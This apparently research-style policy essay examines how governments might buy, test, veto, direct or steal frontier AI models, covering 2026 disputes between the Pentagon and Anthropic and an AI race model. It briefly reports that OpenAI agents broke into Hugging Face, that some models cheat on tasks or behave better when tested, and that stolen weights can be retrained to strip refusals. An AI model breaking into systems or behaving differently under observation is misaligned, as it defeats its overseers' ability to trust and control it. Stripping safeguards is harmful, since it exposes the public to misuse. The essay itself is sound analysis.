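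But if they are right about the timing, the government has little time left to organise a project, which was one of the two most common arguments against one at the workshop. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is now November 2030. The participants' most common reason for intervention was the threat of China catching up. That reason has not clearly become stronger, since the companies have raised their spending and are still ahead of their Chinese competitors.

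In October 2025, the median launch date forecast on *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027. A year later, it was February 2028. If forecasters have a state project in mind, they expect it to start almost three years before general AI arrives, but still think a government will probably not be the first to build it.

Taken together, the events of 2026 probably make the government more likely to take command of a company's project and an agency less likely to build the first system itself, since the agency would have only a few years to catch up.

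## How a state can gain access to or command of a company's model

A government that can't catch up with the leading AI companies may still be able to control what they build. It can buy a company's model, test it before release, veto the release, direct the work or own the company.

| Role | Usual lever | What the state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A contract | How it uses its own access, within the contract |
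| Early tester | A voluntary agreement | Nothing directly, but it can prepare and warn |
| Holder of a veto | Export controls and other restrictions on access | Who may use the model, and so whether the company can release it |
| Director of the work | The Defense Production Act, or a contract the company can't afford to lose | What the company builds and when |
| Owner | Nationalization or purchase | Everything, including safety measures |

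A government needn't take on these roles in order, and its departments can hold different ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using an Anthropic model that the NSA wanted for its own work.

### The levers

A state that buys access to a model gets what the contract allows, but it can also punish a company that rejects its terms, for instance by forbidding its other contractors to use the company's products. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a warning that "regulating by contract" gives the negotiating agency a huge amount of power.

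Early testers can't decide when a model is released, but their findings may persuade the company to wait. Developers also give government testers versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These testers can therefore find out whether a model is able to do tasks it would refuse to do for an ordinary customer. That is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks as well as defending its own.

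US export controls can work as a veto because they also apply within the United States. If a company there shares controlled technology with a foreign national, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Officials can therefore restrict who uses a model even within the company that made it. The leading companies employ many foreign researchers, so a long restriction could obstruct development as well as sales. However, export controls couldn't force a company to build anything or hand over a copy of its model.

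A president might use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, to gain command of a company's model. The act lets the president require companies to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers of very large models report the results of their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ordering a company to retrain a model without its safeguards would go much further. The company could argue that the act covers products it already sells, not a new product it doesn't want to make, and it is unclear who would win.

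Nationalization would be harder still. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. A president who wanted to nationalize an AI developer would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay a fair price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), nearly nine times the annual budget of all US intelligence agencies. If the researchers resigned, the government would own the weights and data centers but would have to find other people to make the next model.

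Buying part of a company costs a government less than buying all of it, but doesn't necessarily bring control. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board.

Officials can also simply ask a company for access to its model or command of it. A company that wants government contracts, permits and a smooth stock-market listing has reasons to agree, and no court reviews a request that the company accepts voluntarily. This kind of pressure rarely leaves a public record, so outsiders probably underestimate it.

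### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the NSA

The main dispute of 2026 began when the Pentagon, while renegotiating a contract with Anthropic, demanded that the company make its Claude model available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The Pentagon's wording would have let the state, rather than the company, decide which uses were allowed. Government lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a secret programme is lawful, and an outsider who doesn't know about the programme can't challenge it in court. Anthropic's wording would have let a private firm rule out uses that Congress had not forbidden, which officials saw as a reason to doubt that the military could rely on the company.

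In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and moved to make its other suppliers stop using the company's products. Pentagon officials had reportedly also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, with which the government would have tried to direct the company rather than just buy from it. The designation instead punished Anthropic by reducing its business with the Pentagon.

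In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company thought a wider release too dangerous. Two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it, and one said that its use was spreading within the department. The military was thus using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. It was unclear what the NSA used Mythos for, but other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

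A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that in late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved supplying Anthropic's models to the NSA, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The agencies lacked the newest chips, and Mythos could run on older ones, so it was supposedly the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks.

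The contract then being finalised barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the phrase "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use it as a template for deals with other companies. If the report is right, Anthropic got much of what the Pentagon had refused it, because an intelligence agency needed the model more than the company needed the sale. A developer that depended on one military customer, as a maker of fighter jets does, would have had much less bargaining power.

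About six Anthropic engineers went to work inside the NSA to help it use Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the NSA has used the model to attack foreign systems. The arrangement gives the NSA access to Anthropic's skills, but not control over Anthropic's work. Anthropic had already decided how to train the model, and the engineers were there to adapt the finished version to the NSA's needs.

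In May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's organisation for digital warfare, announced a task force to put models from companies such as OpenAI and Google on the most highly classified networks and work out how to use them safely. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a Cyber Command officer would lead the task force and most of its technical expertise would come from the NSA's AI Security Center. If the NSA had a better model of its own, Rudd would have had little reason to hurry, unless the model was so secret that even this task force couldn't use it.

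An agency can run a model on a classified network without having full possession of the weights. The network is cut off from the internet, so a copy of the weights has to be stored on its machines, but a cloud company may run those machines for the agency, and a contract can forbid retraining. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the agency could remove the model's safeguards by itself.

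On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the center lacked the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing.

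### The NSA as a tester

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the NSA a formal role in judging companies' models. Officials must develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.

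The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, but lawyers still saw some compulsion in it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary in form" but with a lot of institutional machinery, which a later administration could presumably make mandatory. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", with no deadline for a reply. Because the criteria are secret, a developer would find it hard to dispute a designation.

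This is the closest that an intelligence agency has publicly come to overseeing frontier AI, but the agency's authority covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that was very good at AI research but poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model under the order. The NSA might therefore never have to assess the system that starts an intelligence explosion, although a model good enough at programming to automate AI research would probably be good at hacking too.

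A separate national security memo told the agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). ExecutiveGov reports that it also told them to use several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Using several suppliers makes more sense for a large customer that wants to avoid another dispute like the one with Anthropic than for a government about to take over the leading developer.

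### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took the much stronger step of directing Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, which Anthropic had released to the public, had the same abilities as Mythos but more safeguards. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

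The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By the company's account, the product had hundreds of millions of users.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the suspension. The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, that is, trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down,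 and the government didn't publish its evidence. But if the company's account is accurate, officials suspended access to one of the world's most capable models without being able to show that it was more dangerous than its competitors.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to veto unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

The government relaxed its position within weeks. On 27 June, Anthropic announced that it could again supply Mythos 5 to selected users, MeriTalk reported. These users included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter.

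In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised the government early access to test future models and their safeguards, with help from its technical staff, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, according to GovCon Wire. It also promised research teams to work on the government's priorities. The state thus strengthened its position as a tester after using its veto. The June order had made early access voluntary, but a company that had just lost its best products for 18 days might reasonably feel it had little choice.

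Informal pressure had been less effective. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Bove thought that Anthropic now had more reason to please the government because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose main product officials could switch off.

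On 23 June, DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, and linked this to the supply-chain dispute. Anthropic had by then also disabled the model because of the Commerce Department's directive, so it is hard to tell how much each dispute contributed. Either way, the agency that Porter expected to be first could not rely on keeping access to a model it had not built.

### From "all the models" to a task force

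*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Members of Congress criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. If officials set safety requirements in private meetings, outsiders can't judge whether the requirements make the models safer or just reassure the government as a customer.

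Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme. Access could mean an account on a company's service, a copy on government machines or a test of how well classified networks resist attack, as ExecutiveGov explained. Kosiba didn't name the companies or confirm that any had shown the NSA an unreleased model.

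The White House also told developers that the programme would exclude models whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can study such a model without permission as soon as it is released. But it loses the chance to prepare before the release, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" in restricting Claude, but said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might design the model to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary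 and within the contract.

This gives a customer some influence over a model's design. The Pentagon may end all its business with a company that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks, and may bar contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, and a judge in California had found in a separate case that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Anthropic was considering further appeals.

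A few days later, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed an accord promising to police themselves. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so it gives the state no power to veto or direct what the companies do, though a president may be able to compel them through export controls without going to court.

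On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force is a committee that coordinates policy and will not work as an AI laboratory, so it only superficially resembles the outcome Porter predicted, with the country's top intelligence official in charge of AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

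Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." So the leadership of the US intelligence agencies now has the motive in premise 1, which it probably lacked in 2011. But Clayton seems to want the United States to be first, and its companies already lead. Someone who believes that American companies will win has less reason to replace them with an agency.

### Will the state take over?

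Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected officials to underestimate AI until its power became impossible to ignore, then react as suddenly as governments did to Covid-19 in early 2020. He thought the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no state would leave superintelligence to a start-up. Seth Herd, in his essay on whether governments will control AGI, also expects officials to take control once they understand what is coming.

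Aschenbrenner did not think the government would have to nationalize the companies. They might instead become something like defence contractors, or join a national effort more or less voluntarily. This makes the prediction more plausible, because it avoids the legal obstacles that defeated Truman, but also harder to test. When a supplier has few other buyers, it can be hard to tell whether the government is directing it or is just an unusually big customer.

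*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that states usually remain customers of general technologies. In the early 1960s, for example, the US military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that companies made, and missiles depended on them. The government still let companies design and manufacture the chips, and it got better ones as civilian demand grew. Private firms also ran most of the electricity and telephone networks that the armed forces needed to function.

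The United States took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons when, in 1946, Congress gave a government commission ownership of nearly all the country's nuclear materials and the plants that produced them. But atomic bombs had no civilian customers. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would also take over a service that millions of people and businesses use, and it might slow down the research that made the company worth taking. The reply is therefore strongest if AI remains a general technology that many firms can supply, and weakest if one company suddenly has a system that could disarm a nuclear power, because no state has ever been just a customer for something like that.

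Events in 2026 fit the reply better so far. Agencies negotiated a contract to get Mythos. The government restricted access for 18 days because it feared a jailbreak, then lifted the restriction. The June order rules out a licence, the September accord is voluntary, and the October task force doesn't build anything. No public evidence shows an official deciding when a company should start or stop training a frontier model. That decision is half of the workshop's definition of a government-led project, so buying models and delaying their release would not meet the definition.

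Still, the record counts only a little against Aschenbrenner, because the date he predicted has not arrived. He also made a claim about what officials do once they are alarmed, and in June they went from a letter to a worldwide shutdown in hours, using existing powers and over a fairly modest danger. A system that they thought could give China a decisive strategic advantage would test his claim much better. The state seems more likely to be a customer that is also prepared to use its veto, and to start giving orders about training only if something frightens officials badly.

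Even then, an intelligence agency might not be the one giving the orders. In 2026 the Commerce Department used the veto, the White House approved the NSA's contract, and the Pentagon fought the company in court. The NSA's role was to use models and assess how well they could hack.

### China

China's government has more legal power over its companies but uses less of it publicly. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Ministry of State Security could probably obtain a Chinese company's model by asking, and a company that refused would have little chance of winning in court. It isn't publicly known whether the ministry has done so.

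The Chinese state can also block releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the country's internet regulator. The rules exempt research and internal use, so they restrict public release more than training. The state also sometimes buys influence directly. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

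A few reports suggest that Chinese officials sometimes try to direct the work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek ran into technical trouble, went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and released the model later than planned. If the report is accurate, officials influenced an important technical choice and slowed the company. But DeepSeek could also reverse the choice when it didn't work, which it could hardly have done if the state had been in full command.

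None of this shows that an intelligence agency runs a Chinese frontier project. Private investors or large technology firms fund most of the well-known Chinese developers, and several publish their models' weights, which a Chinese agency can download like anyone else. But if the Chinese government took command of a company, it would face fewer obstacles from courts, shareholders or the press than the US government would, and foreigners might not find out for some time.

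### Britain

Britain's intelligence agencies have said that they have access to Mythos, an American model, through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios. The institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Developers have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic, for example, cited the institute's work among the pre-launch tests of Fable's safeguards.

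GCHQ can get early use of a frontier model without a training budget or a public dispute over a contract. But it has no say in how an American company trains its models, and the US government can cut off its access. The directive of 12 June applied to every foreign national, with no exception for allies, so it would have covered British officials even if Anthropic had found a way to keep its American customers connected.

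Britain's best chance of gaining more control over a company's model is with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A law that took effect in 2022 lets British ministers block or undo takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but it doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

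## Theft of models and methods

A state that can't build, buy or command a leading model may still be able to steal one. Theft suits an intelligence agency much better than AI research does. Agencies already employ people who break into foreign networks and recruit informants, and they can easily tell whether an operation has obtained the weights.

Theft also avoids most of the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reports that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, but estimates that a thief could run such a model for less than a cent per thousand words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

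The NSA has less to gain from theft than most agencies. The best models are American, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that US agencies, unlike Chinese ones, can't lawfully spy on American companies to get their technology. Most known Chinese frontier models have open weights, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes, so the NSA can download them. China's Ministry of State Security has much more reason to steal, since the models it would most like to have are owned by American companies that restrict access from China.

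### Weights and methods

Someone who steals weights gets a working model immediately, but it soon becomes outdated. If Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind American ones, a stolen copy of a newly released American model would give them an advantage for about seven months, until their own models caught up. The thief could extend that advantage by retraining the stolen model or stealing the next one.

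Stolen methods, such as training code and the reasons for choosing particular data, stay useful longer than stolen models because they help the thief train successors. They are also harder to protect. RAND observes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, whereas the weights take up terabytes, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to copy the weights. But methods are of little use without chips, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

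Some of the knowledge is also hard to write down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, which people mostly learn by working with better researchers. The essay argues that spying will matter most if progress depends on a few abstract insights, which a spy can easily pass on, and less if developers mainly need to make existing kinds of model bigger.

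If a stolen model could do AI research, there would be less difference between stealing weights and stealing methods. The weights would contain some of the know-how that a spy can't write down, and the thief could use copies of the model to develop a successor.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from its owner's computers, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI industry (CNN, *US claims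 Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*). Anthropic has separately alleged that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. 80,000 Hours also credits them with inventiveness, especially at getting more out of fewer chips. The accusations are against companies rather than an intelligence agency, although Just Security warns that the copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

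### How well companies can protect their models

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and defined five security levels. Each level should stop a more capable kind of attacker than the level below it.

| Level | What it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
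| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much a state wants a particular model. SL4 covers operations that the leading state groups can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers an operation that may last for years and cost up to $1 billion. That is less than 1% of the annual budget of the US intelligence agencies, so a rich state that thought a model could decide the future would probably consider it cheap.

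RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The main difficulty is that companies sell access to their models over the internet, while the best protection is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

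More recent assessments suggest companies are still well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at about SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* guessed that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, and companies don't publish enough detail for anyone to check them.

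*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes several lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In the most serious, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April, on the day the company began its limited release. They used the model, but no one has reported that they took the weights. If this group could get in through a contractor, a state probably could have done so easily.

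The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls meant to bring companies to the top security level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so a model that can speed up AI research may exist before anyone can protect it from a determined state.

### What states are known to have stolen

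There is little public evidence that states have stolen the weights of leading models. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for records of any attempts. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that few thefts of weights are known. RAND counted one or perhaps two cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, but didn't blame a state for either.

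Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, say insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that his American employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The insiders are unnamed, and nobody has publicly verified what they said. Harris and Harris have better evidence for the theft of methods, including the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms.

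The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one AI company was unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. But an agency that stole a model to use in secret would have no reason to release a lookalike. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

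Distillation by Chinese companies is some evidence against widespread theft. If the Chinese state had the weights of the best American models and shared them with its companies, those companies would have less reason to open thousands of fake accounts to query the same models. However, an agency might keep stolen weights to itself to avoid revealing that it had them.

### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

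The Soviet Union's theft of atomic secrets is the best-known case of a state using spies to catch up in a race for a powerful technology. Its spies in the Manhattan Project made up less than 0.1% of the staff, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The material included methods for separating uranium, plans of the plant at Oak Ridge and the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate spies.

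That design was especially valuable because the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's supply, which made it slow and expensive for Soviet engineers to produce enough enriched uranium for the simplest kind of bomb. They could make plutonium from poorer ore, but a plutonium bomb needs a more complicated design, in which explosives squeeze the core until a chain reaction begins. The stolen design helped them get around the ore shortage, and a stolen training method that needed fewer chips could weaken today's export controls in the same way.

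The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the spies probably saved two or three years. The Soviet Union would have succeeded anyway because it had excellent physicists and chemists and competent engineers, and its scientists had made good progress on chain reactions by 1941. Their expertise also let them make good use of the stolen information.

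Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that the stolen material reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues in response that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and that even a small gain could matter. For example, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter the Americans.

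The Soviet case is a better guide to stolen methods than to stolen weights, because the spies delivered designs and the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and factories. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Stolen methods mostly help a state that is already close behind, as the Soviet Union was. But even a state with almost no AI industry could use stolen weights if it had enough chips to run them.

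### What happens to the safety training

A stolen copy of a model's weights keeps the effects of any safety training. If a company has trained its model to refuse to help with biological weapons, the stolen copy will refuse too at first. But the thief can retrain it, and RAND considers the barrier to unrestricted use low once someone has the weights. The thief also avoids the company's other protections, such as monitoring for suspicious requests and closing abusers' accounts.

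An agency that stole a model would probably want to remove refusals that got in its way but keep any training that made the model honest with its operators and willing to follow their instructions. It could still damage that training by accident while removing the refusals, particularly if it didn't know how the company had trained the model.

The thief might not get the version that customers use. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards and are used for testing, and models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. A thief who took one of these without its documentation could easily misunderstand what it had.

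An agency that stole a model's weights would still lack the people who trained it and probably most of their records. The company's staff may know that the model cheats on certain tasks or behaves better when a task looks like a test. The agency would have to rediscover these faults, much as Soviet scientists had to recheck stolen bomb designs. Unlike a bomb design, which either works or doesn't, a model can work very well for months before a hidden fault matters.

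Outside safety research can affect a stolen model even if the thief has never read the research, provided that the company used it in training and the thief doesn't undo the result. Research that improves a company's monitoring doesn't affect a stolen model unless the thief sets up similar monitoring.

### Shorter leads and more secrecy

If a rival can steal the leading company's newest model, the company's lead may last only as long as the theft takes. The company would still have its chips, its staff and whatever it builds next, so Harris and Harris exaggerate when they say that until American companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." But a company that expects a rival to steal its model will be less willing to delay that model for several months of safety work.

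It will also have reason to become more secretive. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Such limits could keep out safety researchers as well as spies, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could make it harder to recognise a system with the wrong goals. Stricter vetting can also backfire. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

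A company has a strong reason to accept the state's help, and perhaps some of its control, if only the state can protect it from other states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding as one reason the private sector may be unable to manage very powerful AI alone. It also lists stolen weights among the crises a government project should prepare for. The concern is justified because US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, as did the army-run Manhattan Project.

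### Whether a thief can be first

A thief can't be the first to have a model, because someone else has to build it first. The maker keeps the original and has probably started on a successor. The maker may also have far more chips. If the United States and China each used all their AI computing power to run the same model, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one, which would be a large advantage in a race to automate AI research.

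An agency that stole a model could still be the first to use it for something important. The company that built the model might spend months testing it before using it for AI research, or the company's government might restrict it, as happened with Fable. An agency less worried about accidents could start using its copy on the first day.

An intelligence agency could also steal a nearly finished system. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, takes what it needs, sabotages the company's remaining work and lets Chinese companies finish the system. The agency would then have helped China to be first without doing much AI research itself. This would be much harder than copying a file, because the sabotage would have to delay the American company long enough to make up for China's shortage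 of chips.

An agency with few chips would probably do better to use a stolen model for a narrower purpose, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, because that would take far less computing power than building the next model.

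## How a race changes the safety a developer chooses

Making a system safer takes time, researchers and computing power that a developer could have used to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Countries may face the same trade-off if they think other countries aren't taking similar precautions. This pressure supports a version of the futility argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. If the leader of a race, whether an agency or a company, can't use any safety measure that slows it down, then researchers could publish excellent methods that it would have to leave unused.

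### A simple race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a competition between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

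Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, and a team that wins safely gets 1. A team that loses to a rival's safe AI gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team rates a rival's safe success than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team builds safe AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the closest follower by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which is worth almost s − D. Overtaking is better when

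s − D > s(1 − e), or s × e > D

The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay in front, the follower cuts again, and so on in small steps. This stops when s × e has fallen to D, so the leader ends up with

s = D/e (or 1, if D is larger than e)

For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the follower would get 0.5 by accepting defeat to a perfectly safe leader and nearly 0.7 by overtaking, so it would try to overtake. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking and the leader wins with a 40% risk of disaster.

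Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule and calculate that, with n teams and µ below e, the average risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). This agrees with the rule because the best of n teams leads the next by µ/(n + 1) on average.

In the paper every team has the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. Even a leader with no ill will towards anyone has to cut its safety, since otherwise a more reckless team would win. It therefore matters who is first, because the Chinese government might well consider a victory by the NSA worse than one by Google. If so, the NSA would need a larger lead than Google to be equally safe.

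Higher enmity always raises the risk in this model. Adding teams usually raises it too, because the leader is then likely to have a rival close behind. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In that model, each new company leads all the companies to devote a larger share of their resources to speed.

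The most surprising result concerns information. The formulas in the 2013 paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but they seldom win if capabilities vary a lot. When every team knows every team's capability, even a strong leader cuts its safety if it sees a rival close behind. This makes full knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, though the order can reverse when enmity is low and capability varies little, as the second row shows.

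### Cheaper safety

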